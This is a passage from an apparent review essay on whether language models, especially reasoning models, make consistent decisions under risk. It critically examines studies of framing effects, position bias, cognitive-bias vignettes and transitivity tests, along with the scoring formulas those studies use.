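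*Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare an original machine-learning research design with a copy containing a deliberate flaw. Models often picked the original in one order but not in the other. In more than 86 percent of these cases, the more capable models correctly described the flaw when they picked the original. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 percent, even though its position bias was among the most visible. It could evidently recognize the flaw and still change its choice when the designs were swapped. Several models thought before answering and still showed the effect of order. They wrote longer thinking traces and reported less confidence when the original came second.

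Reasoning models can therefore be almost unaffected by the order of the options in simple gambles but still be affected by it in harder judgments. The gamble result comes from a setting where they can easily settle every choice by calculation.

### What the gain-and-loss score measures

A test of frame invariance should change only the description, as the two versions of the disease problem do. Ge and colleagues' gain and loss versions also differ in their outcomes, because they made the loss version by putting "lose" in front of the amounts in their prompts. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, and a person may reasonably take a risk with one and not with the other.

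The scoring formula is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) is the share of answers choosing a given option when the amounts are winnings, and p(loss) is the share choosing the matching option when they are losses. If a model takes the gamble in 80 percent of answers about winnings and 30 percent of those about losses, its score is 1 − |0.8 − 0.7|, or 0.9. To score well, a model has to reverse its choice when winnings become losses.

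A risk-neutral agent always reverses its choice when gains become losses. In their slides, Ge and colleagues give the example of a sure payoff of 3.5 against an 80 percent chance of 5. The gamble is worth 4 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. When the amounts are losses, the gamble loses 4 on average, so the agent accepts the sure loss of 3.5. Its p(gain) is 1 and its p(loss) is 0, which gives a perfect score.

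Now take a cautious agent with these fixed utilities:

| Outcome | −5 | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −100 | −60 | 0 | 30 | 35 |

With winnings, the sure 3.5 has a utility of 30 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 35, or 28, so the agent takes the sure payoff. With losses, the sure option has a utility of −60 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × −100, or −80, so the agent takes the sure option again. The agent uses one set of utilities throughout, ranks both pairs by expected utility and breaks none of the axioms. But p(gain) and p(loss) are both 0, so its frame consistency is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0.

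The same thing can happen in all three of the experiment's pairs. Option B always has the smaller amount at stake, so a sufficiently cautious agent with one fixed utility function would choose B in all six questions and score zero on the full set of stated gambles.

Other agents get scores that are just as misleading. The table shows how the formula would grade five of them on the example from the slides:

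| Agent | With winnings | With losses | Frame score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | gamble | sure loss | 1 |
| Cautious throughout | sure gain | sure loss | 0 |
| Cautious with winnings, bold with losses | sure gain | gamble | 1 |
| Chooses by coin flip | either | either | 1 |
| Always picks the first option | first | first | 0 |

An agent that is cautious with gains and bold with losses gets a perfect score, and this is the attitude Tversky and Kahneman used to explain the disease problem. An agent with no preferences also gets a perfect score if the experimenter takes enough samples. These cases may help explain why people scored much closer to the reasoning models than to the chat models, which surprised Ge and colleagues. When the odds of losses were stated, people as a group were close to evenly split, and an even split on losses limits how low the score can go.

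The last row of the table casts doubt on the chat models' low frame scores, because position bias alone can produce a low score. Within each option order, a model that always picks the first option chooses the same gamble with winnings and with losses, so it scores zero when the formula is applied to each order separately. The chat models had a lot of position bias, which may partly explain their low scores.

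Caution may have lowered the chat models' scores as well. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in choices between portfolios. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, taking the gamble on between 10.8 and 38.1 percent of trials. Only GPT-4o mini took it more than half the time. Mild caution seems common among language models, and this formula lowers a model's score whenever caution decides a choice.

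*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1979, which does keep the outcomes fixed. In the first question, the respondent has received 1,000 and chooses between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, the respondent has received 2,000 and chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer a final gain of 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first question and the gamble in the second, and no fixed utility function over final amounts can justify both choices.

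Bini and colleagues gave twelve models from four companies this pair and other classic questions. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the human majority on one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus matched it on four. The results show that a more capable chat model can depart further from expected utility, but they don't show whether reasoning training would help, because the models all predate the spread of reasoning models.

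Ge and colleagues' second pair could be made into the same kind of test. The respondent would first receive 5,000, then choose between a sure loss of 1,500 and a 20 percent chance of losing the whole 5,000. These options amount to a sure 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of 5,000. A consistent agent would make the same choice in both versions, and the score would have to compare p(gain) with p(loss) directly. Everyday vignettes such as those in Kraishan's experiment are another way to change the wording while keeping the facts fixed.

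The gain-and-loss result confirms that the reasoning models followed expected value for losses as well as gains, but it is weak evidence that they are less affected by framing.

### Stated odds and lists of outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience instead of reading its odds. Ge and colleagues tested models for a similar difference, which they call the description-history gap, by comparing choices made from stated odds with choices made from a history of outcomes. The models read a finished list instead of drawing the outcomes themselves, so they didn't have to decide when to stop sampling, but they still had to work out the odds.

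Every leading commercial model moved away from expected value when it chose from histories, and became more like the human participants. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the chat models. The DeepSeek chat model's β for gains fell from 181 to 11, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed high. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw histories.

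The leading chat models did worse with 20 outcomes than with 100, and the leading reasoning models' results changed less between the two. This is evidence that the lists were not simply too long for the models to handle. Even 100 outcomes are only a small fraction of the text these models can take in at once.

Open-weight reasoning models performed worse than the commercial ones. When the odds were stated, their choices were almost identical across models, with correlations of at least 0.98. When they were given histories instead, nearly all of them changed their choices sharply, mostly away from expected value, though the larger models stayed closer to it. The table compares three reasoning or mathematics models with chat versions from the same families. Each cell gives β for gains, then for losses.

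| Model | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

The Qwen2.5 mathematics model lost nearly all its decisiveness when it had to read histories. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 reasoning models stayed decisive, although the open reasoning models as a group moved away from expected value. A model can stay decisive while moving away from expected value if it misreads the histories in the same way each time, or if it applies a rule other than expected value.

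Part of the gap may reflect the information in the histories rather than inconsistency, because a short history can misrepresent the odds. In 20 draws from the 80 percent chance of 5,000, the average payout will fall below 3,500 about 9 percent of the time and equal it exactly about 11 percent of the time. With the first pair, 20 draws from each gamble are barely better than a coin flip at revealing which has the higher true average. If the benchmark uses the true odds, a model that averages the payouts correctly will sometimes get a lower score than it deserves. Misleading histories can't explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models, since both saw the same ones.

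The contrast matters for how far the clusters extend, because a spreadsheet or a patient's record looks more like a history than like a gamble with stated odds. On this evidence, a test that always states the odds will make models look better than they are, and will do so more for open reasoning models than for the leading commercial ones.

### Thinking, mathematics and the stages of training

The clusters don't show whether thinking or training causes the difference, partly because Ge and colleagues don't report the models' thinking settings. GPT-5.1's reasoning effort is "none" by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* documentation. If the experiment used that default, GPT-5.1 matched the expected-value maximizer without a thinking phase.

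The opposite doubt applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell into the chat cluster. Google's *Gemini thinking* guide says that the model thinks by default. But OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, says on its *Gemini 2.5 Flash API* page that it leaves thinking off unless the user asks for it. Ge and colleagues sent all their questions through a single interface, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have thought about every gamble or about none of them, depending on which interface they used.

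The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer adds to the uncertainty, especially for DeepSeek-R1, whose thinking averaged more than 1,024 tokens at every setting in Kraishan's experiment. Simple gambles may need less thinking than the questions in that experiment, but the limit could still have cut off some of DeepSeek-R1's longer answers.

Thinking appears to have an effect of its own. When Tak and colleagues ran the same models with thinking off, the chance of choosing a gamble often barely changed as its expected value rose. With thinking on, the models usually declined the gamble when it was worth less than the alternative and took it when it was worth more, switching sharply near the point where the two were equal.

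Ge and colleagues use the open-weight pairs to study the effect of training. In all three families, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was much more decisive with stated odds and closer to expected value. They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The Qwen2.5 pair partly supports this, because its mathematics model has no separate thinking phase, although it can still write out its working in the answer. However, chat training could itself reduce consistency, so mathematics training may not explain the whole difference.

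The checkpoints of Olmo 3 narrow the question down. The table follows its reasoning version through each stage of training, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Each cell again gives β for gains, then for losses:

| Olmo 3 reasoning version, after | 7B, stated odds | 7B, histories | 32B, stated odds | 32B, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 / 509 | 21.7 / 10.6 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 418 / 355 |
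| Training on pairs of replies | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 563 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 235 |

Ge and colleagues suspect the supervised stage because they see no systematic effect from either of the two later stages. The results for stated odds fit that view. Both sizes of the model were already highly decisive after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The small chat version started from the small model's checkpoint at that point and was then fine-tuned on chat examples, after which its β with stated odds fell from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses. The earlier examples seem to have made the model more decisive, and the chat examples seem to have reversed part of that increase.

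When the 7B model had to work out the odds from histories, its β rose during training on pairs of replies, from 21.7 to at least 1,000 for gains and from 10.6 to 824 for losses. The 32B model also became more decisive at that stage, though by less. These increases are hard to reconcile with the view that only the supervised stage matters, at least when the model has to work out the odds itself.

Reinforcement learning added no visible gain in either condition, and β for losses with histories fell in both sizes. But many fits had already reached the upper limit of 1,000, so any further improvement would not have shown. The checkpoints also come from a single family of models, tested on three pairs of gambles. Rewards for correct answers are probably not necessary for this kind of consistency, since Olmo 3 showed most of it with stated odds before reinforcement learning began. Such rewards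 may still have helped in other models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any supervised examples.

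## Framing and other biases in everyday decisions

A manager who has to divide a budget or rate a supplier can't find the answer by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, so arithmetic skill helps much less than it does with simple gambles. When Kraishan tested models on such decisions, the reasoning models were no less biased than the chat models. Other researchers have found that reasoning helps, but mainly on questions that a short calculation can settle.

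### Thirty workplace vignettes

Kraishan used thirty short scenarios from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues published in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Each scenario has two versions that differ in one detail. Some test anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. In the first version, the model chooses what share of a budget to spend from eleven options between 0 and 100 percent. In the second, it must first say whether the manager intends to spend more than, for example, 87 percent.

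Kraishan measured the effect of the changed detail with this score:

bias score = k × (average answer in the second version − average answer in the first) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The factor k is +1 or −1 and is meant to make the score positive when answers shift in the direction psychologists have found in people. Suppose a model's average answer is option 6 (50 percent) without the anchor and option 7.6 (66 percent) with it. If k is +1, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16. A score of 0 means the detail made no difference on average, and a score of 1 or −1 means the model's answers moved from one end of the scale to the other.

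Five vignettes test each of six biases. The table gives the average score over all models and thinking settings.

| Bias | What differs between the two versions | Average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Whether the question first mentions a number | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Whether a performance figure has a positive or negative description | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
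| Loss aversion | Whether a sure gain or a gamble comes first | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | Whether the model has already decided on its proposal when it reads objections | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Whether the model or someone else made an earlier, doubtful decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Whether the model reads a recent example of the outcome it must predict | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

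Kraishan tested seven models from four families: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model received each version ten times per thinking setting, for 12,350 calls in all. Kraishan compared DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model with chat models from the same families, and compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with the same models with thinking turned off.

### No less bias with more thinking

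Kraishan dropped the sign from each score to compare the strength of the biases regardless of direction. The reasoning models scored slightly higher than their chat counterparts in all four families. The largest gap was in GPT-5.1, which scored 0.299 with thinking on and 0.243 with it off. The average difference across the families was +0.031 (p = .157). If reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16 percent of the time, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning adds bias.

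The result is better evidence against a large benefit from reasoning. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so even the estimate most favourable to reasoning lowers the score by only 0.010, compared with chat models' scores of around 0.25.

No model's bias reliably fell as it used more thinking tokens, either. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.003 with each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but this mostly reflects the difference between having thinking on and off. The dual-process prediction therefore failed, at least for the fairly short reasoning these models produced.

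Anchoring persisted at every length of reasoning, and all seven models showed it, with average scores from 0.11 to 0.20. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have reduced anchoring slightly more than thinking did. When Kraishan tried this, anchoring fell on all five items, by an average of 0.015, or only about a tenth of the effect. With five items, that drop is just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

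The experiment's main weakness is that it has only five items per bias. Having a model answer the same items repeatedly doesn't add independent tests, and all thirty vignettes come from one benchmark. After correction for testing six biases, only the estimates for anchoring and framing differed reliably from zero.

The loss-aversion score is also a poor measure of inconsistency. Each item offers a sure gain and a gamble, and its two versions differ only in which comes first. Malberg and colleagues count a model as loss-averse if it prefers the sure gain in both positions, which is a reasonable way to detect a preference for safe options. But a model that always strongly prefers the gamble gets the largest possible score despite choosing consistently, because its answer moves from one end of the scale to the other when the options swap. A model that always picks the first option gets 0, even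 though its choice changes with the order.

A higher score on these items can therefore mean a firmer preference. Reasoning models chose more decisively in Ge and colleagues' gambles, and if they did so here too, that would count as extra bias on Kraishan's measure. A rise of 0.19 on the five loss-aversion items would account for the whole pooled difference of 0.031. A larger rise could hide a small improvement on the other twenty-five items.

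Kraishan suggests that the models may have favoured the gamble because it had the higher expected value, but under the benchmark's formula it doesn't always. The gamble offers an even chance of winning a prize more than twice the sure gain or losing an amount equal to the sure gain. If the sure gain is $100 and the prize is $250, the gamble is worth $75 on average. Its expected value is higher only when the prize exceeds $300, three times the sure gain. If some prizes were above that threshold and others below it, this could help explain why the five items gave such different results.

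### Whether the framing effect is reversed

The framing vignettes are simpler than the disease problem. Each gives a performance figure, and the respondent gives a rating on a seven-point scale. One version might say that a supplier delivers 80 percent of orders on time, and the other that it delivers 20 percent late. People tend to give a higher rating after the positive description. Kraishan's average score of −0.336 corresponds to a two-point shift on the scale, apparently in the opposite direction, and all seven models had negative scores.

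As with the disease problem, a model that showed the reverse of the usual effect would still violate frame invariance. Someone who rates the supplier 5 after reading "80 percent on time" and 3 after reading "20 percent late" has rated the same supplier differently. A model that gives a 3 to the first description and a 5 to the second is just as inconsistent.

The models may not have reversed the human pattern, though. Malberg and colleagues ran their framing tests on twenty older models and found an average score of +0.41, in the human direction. Their formula subtracts the second answer from the first, whereas Kraishan's subtracts the first from the second. Kraishan reports applying k as the benchmark specifies it. Unless k also changed sign to match, a human-like framing effect would come out negative.

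Suppose a model rates the supplier 5 under the positive description and 3 under the negative one. Malberg and colleagues divide the difference by the larger answer, which gives (5 − 3) ÷ 5, or +0.40. With the same k, Kraishan's formula gives (3 − 5) ÷ 6, or −0.33. These figures are very close to the two studies' reported averages, so their models may have behaved similarly. Kraishan attributes the disagreement to other differences, such as newer models and repeated sampling, and doesn't discuss the order of subtraction. The released scoring code should show whether k changed sign.

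Inverted signs wouldn't affect the comparison between reasoning and chat models, which ignores the sign. But they would reverse another of Kraishan's findings. As Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 used more thinking tokens, their scores moved slightly further below zero. Kraishan reads this as a drift away from human behaviour, but if the signs are inverted, the models drifted towards it.

Other recent work mostly finds framing effects in the same direction as in humans. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions, with the same probabilities worded as gains or as losses. The wording changed the recommendation in 32 percent of cases. In over 90 percent of those changes, loss wording turned a "yes" into "uncertain" or an "uncertain" into "no". Each model also judged the risk higher, on average, under loss wording.

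Real reversals of the human pattern do occur, however. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested one model, Jev, on the original and edited versions of a framing problem. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses to the edited version, whatever the wording. Yet loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by about 11 percentage points, whereas such wording tends to make risk more attractive to people. Jev's choices alone would not have revealed this effect.

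### Questions that a calculation can settle

Reasoning models did much better in a larger study. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using questions built from 220 scenarios. The study's resistance score is 1 minus the share of answers that show the expected human bias, so a model that gives the biased answer 40 percent of the time scores 0.6.

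The table compares a chat model with two reasoning models of the same size and family. One is QwQ-32B, Qwen's own reasoning model, and the other is a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B, chat | QwQ-32B | R1-trained Qwen, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.602 | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | 0.401 | 0.587 | 0.515 |
| Interpretation (reading good or bad into an ambiguous event) | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.814 |
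| Prospect theory (avoiding a gamble that might lose) | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.687 |
| Confirmation | 0.922 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| Anchoring | 0.723 | 0.776 | 0.728 |
| Availability | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.944 |

In Knipper and colleagues' results, both reasoning models improved most on framing, but their resistance to representativeness and interpretation bias also rose, by 0.11 to 0.19. The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning gives special protection against framing, with no comparable gain on other biases. Anchoring barely changed in the R1-trained model, and it also persisted in Kraishan's experiment.

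The advantage also varies with the chat model used for comparison. Among 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, R1 training was associated with a rise in framing resistance from 0.365 to 0.826, but also with a fall in resistance to overattribution from 0.632 to 0.435. For 70-billion-parameter Llama models, framing resistance rose only from 0.697 to 0.717, and the average over all eight biases was almost unchanged. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o4-mini had nearly equal averages (0.821 and 0.822), although o4-mini resisted framing better.

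The framing questions probably explain much of the gain. In the paper's example, a patient chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11 percent mortality rate and the other with an 83 percent success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon succeeds 89 percent of the time and is the better choice. A reasoning model that writes out this step will get the question right.

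Kraishan's framing vignettes present only one of the two descriptions at a time. A model that reads only that 20 percent of deliveries are late can work out that 80 percent are on time, but that doesn't settle whether the supplier deserves a 3 or a 5. The model also has less reason to do the subtraction, because the question doesn't call for a comparison. Reasoning could therefore improve performance on the surgeon question without making the supplier ratings less dependent on wording.

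*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* provides some evidence that translating between descriptions matters. When the researchers put the probabilities into one standard form, the share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. A reasoning model could in principle do this conversion itself on every question. Kraishan's results suggest that the models either didn't do so or did it without changing their ratings.

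More capable chat models also do better on questions with correct answers. Bini and colleagues asked their twelve models ten questions about beliefs, such as how to account for base rates (how common something is in the first place), as well as questions about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly gave the rational answer on two of the belief questions, the smaller but newer Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. These were all chat models, so models can improve on such questions without reasoning training, although it may well help.

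### Choices that no calculation can settle

The newer and larger models, by contrast, gave more human-like answers to Bini and colleagues' questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got all ten belief questions right, mostly gave the human answer on five of the six preference questions. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs, but they didn't test either explanation. Telling the models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility made both kinds of answer only modestly more rational.

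*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) included reasoning models. Five models (counting Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off and on as two) chose between a safe, a moderate and a risky option in seven scenarios described in words. The options had the same expected value. In a championship game, for example, a team could gain half a point for certain, one point with a 50 percent chance or two points with a 25 percent chance. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 25 times.

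Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2, from least to most risky, and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive result means the model took more risk when facing losses, as people tend to do.

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | GPT-4o (chat) | o3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.84 | +1.64 |
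| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.43 | +0.27 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Trade route conflict | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

Thinking made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Its average absolute effect over the seven scenarios was 0.57 both with and without thinking. Payne likewise found no systematic difference between reasoning models and other models.

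Payne also reports that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but this is only partly true. The border dispute and the maritime crisis had larger effects than the business merger. However, the championship game, a civilian scenario, had by far the largest effects, and the career scenario's effects were about as large as the military ones, though in the opposite direction.

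These shifts are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem, because the two versions often describe different situations, and the models may have been responding to the facts as well as the wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. Half a point is valuable in a tied game and nearly worthless to a team that far behind, so a sensible coach would take more risk in the second case. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice. In the military scenarios, o3's explanations refer to restoring lost sovereignty in one case and securing additional control in another.

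Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices as pure mathematics. Both models called the options equal every time, in both the gain and loss versions. But in the working that Payne reproduces, o3 assumes that value is proportional to the payoff. The options must be equal on that assumption, so a model needs only correct arithmetic to reach that answer.

In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85 percent of the time but still tended to take more risk when facing losses. The options had equal expected values, so o3 chose between them based on considerations such as deterrence and the risk of escalation. This reasoning made good use of the story but did not make o3's choice any less dependent on how the story presented the situation.

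### Other reasons the results differ

Kraishan's findings may differ from those of Knipper and colleagues partly because of how they scored answers. Knipper and colleagues count an answer as biased only if it goes in the direction humans show, so a model with a reversed framing effect would look resistant. Kraishan therefore regards the two findings as compatible. That explanation works only if the reversal is real. If it merely reflects inverted signs, the findings more likely differ because Knipper and colleagues' questions let a model calculate the better option.

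Repeated sampling matters less. Malberg and colleagues took one answer per prompt at temperature zero, while Kraishan averaged ten at temperature 1. Random variation could distort a single answer, but it would tend to cancel out over Malberg and colleagues' thousand framing tests per model, and it couldn't plausibly turn an average of +0.41 into −0.34. It is more of a problem when Kraishan takes absolute values, because a model with variable answers will then score above zero even if the changed detail has no effect. If thinking changes how much answers vary, that will show up as a difference in bias.

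Model generation could also matter. Malberg and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, while Kraishan tested models from 2025. Kraishan suggests that heavier training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality into the opposite bias. But o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 also date from 2025, and in most of Payne's scenarios they took more risk when facing losses, as people do. Newer models may behave differently on particular questions, but there is little sign of a general reversal.

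Some researchers already treat framing as a problem mainly for models that answer directly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether extra information would make such models less sensitive to wording. The gap between their choices under gain and loss wording shrank to within ten percentage points in only two of eighteen combinations of model and amount of information. The study left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. But that finding comes from money gambles that a calculation could settle, so it is a poor guide to how reasoning models would respond to a reworded everyday decision.

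## Transitivity and stable rankings

A model whose choices follow a single ranking can never choose in a cycle, so researchers use transitivity to test whether a model has a ranking. They can run this test on outcomes without payoffs or probabilities, such as a new law, where a good score is less likely to come from arithmetic. In the most direct comparison, thinking made choices fit a ranking better in five of six models. However, a model can also score well on the main measure by ignoring the details of the options.

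### The claim that coherence grows with capability

The idea that more capable models have more coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues. They assembled 510 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They then tried to fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, to the choices. They based their conclusion on the finding that larger models' choices fitted such a function better.

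Wang and colleagues found that more capable models produce fewer cycles, which fits this claim. Their models chose between questions to answer and between work tasks to start. On the questions, the correlation between a model's capability score and its rate of cycles (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67. But each model saw each pair only once, with the two options in random order, so position bias alone could produce cycles.

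Wang and colleagues corrected the strength of preferences for position bias, but they counted cycles from the raw choices. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which chance could easily produce (p = .42). They argue that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause, which is reasonable for a user who sees only the choices. But a model that has a ranking and also favours the first option differs from a model with no ranking, because averaging over both orders can recover its ranking.

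The models that thought before choosing had less position bias. A thinking model with the average bias would pick its favoured position 63 percent of the time when choosing between two equally attractive questions, compared with 79 percent for a model without thinking. For work tasks, the figures were 64 and 92 percent. But the thinking models were more capable, averaging 42 on the capability index against 26 for the others, and no model ran both with and without thinking. Results were mixed for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a pretrained network. R1 had less than half of V3's bias on questions, but slightly more than V3 on work tasks, where V3 had almost none.

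Other research suggests that tuning a model for conversation may matter too. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) compared five base versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3, which had only been pretrained, with five versions tuned for chat or instructions. It used gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky designed in 1969 to draw people into cycles, along with two later sets. In one of Tversky's sets, the chance of winning rises in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. A person who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize in every neighbouring pair, but may notice the difference between the first and last gambles and take the better odds, which completes a cycle.

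Song and colleagues ran 600 statistical tests and found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The base models may have passed only because their preferences between gambles were weak. A model that picks at random is compatible with both of the transitivity models that Song and colleagues tested, because choice rates near 50 percent don't contradict any ranking.

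The study included no reasoning models, and these gambles would be a poor test of them. Expected value rises steadily along Tversky's sequence, from $1.46 to $1.83, so if a model calculates expected value and chooses the higher one, its choices will never form a cycle.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not extend to new options. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by making slightly better and worse versions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They arranged these in ladders of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original outcome in the middle. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from one that barely works to an excellent one. They kept 100 of 146 ladders after GPT-5.5 audited them.

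Models then chose between each rung and each of the same 30 statements about other matters. If a model chooses the fourth rung over one of these statements, it should also choose the fifth rung over that statement, because the fifth is a better version of the same outcome. Its preferences form a cycle if it chooses the fourth rung over the statement, the statement over the fifth rung, and the fifth rung over the fourth.

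Ajayi and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times, half in each option order, and recorded how often the rung won. The seven win rates form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves, one for every pairing of a ladder with a statement. Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A curve of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 passes because it never falls. If the fifth number were 0.45, the curve would fail despite its clear upward trend. The researchers therefore also used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test for trends across ordered groups to count the curves with a statistically significant rise. The table gives both percentages for the six models that ran with thinking off and on.

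| Model | Never falls, off | Never falls, on | Significant rise, off | Significant rise, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Thinking raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models, but by only 4 points in Opus 4.6 and 2 in Nemotron. Strict monotonicity fell by almost 9 points in GLM-4.5.

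Strict monotonicity did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without thinking, and Nano with thinking scored higher than the full model without it. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

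The scores are low partly because a single dip in six steps fails the whole curve. If dips occurred independently at each step, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 58.6 percent with thinking would correspond to a dip at about 8.5 percent of steps, and its rate of 41.3 percent without thinking to a dip at about 14 percent.

Unclear ladders can't easily explain all of these dips. When GPT-5.4 with thinking compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99.4 percent of the time. Even if all of its errors involved neighbouring rungs, it would have picked the worse neighbour only about 2 percent of the time. Yet the better rung did not always do better than the worse one when each was compared with something else.

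Thinking didn't always help here, even though these direct choices come close to having a right answer. Accuracy rose slightly in all three GPT-5.4 models but fell from 98.8 to 98.2 percent in Opus 4.6, from 98.6 to 97.5 in GLM-4.5 and from 97.7 to 94.2 in Nemotron.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that thinking helped least on subjects where models were already inconsistent, such as religion and personal freedom. They infer that thinking brings out a ranking the model already has but does not create one. The evidence is thin because only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom. GPT-5.4's score on religion rose from 7 to 10 percent, or from two curves out of 30 to three. Across the GPT-5.4 models, the least consistent model, Nano, gained the most, which is the reverse of the pattern across subjects.

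### When a flat curve passes

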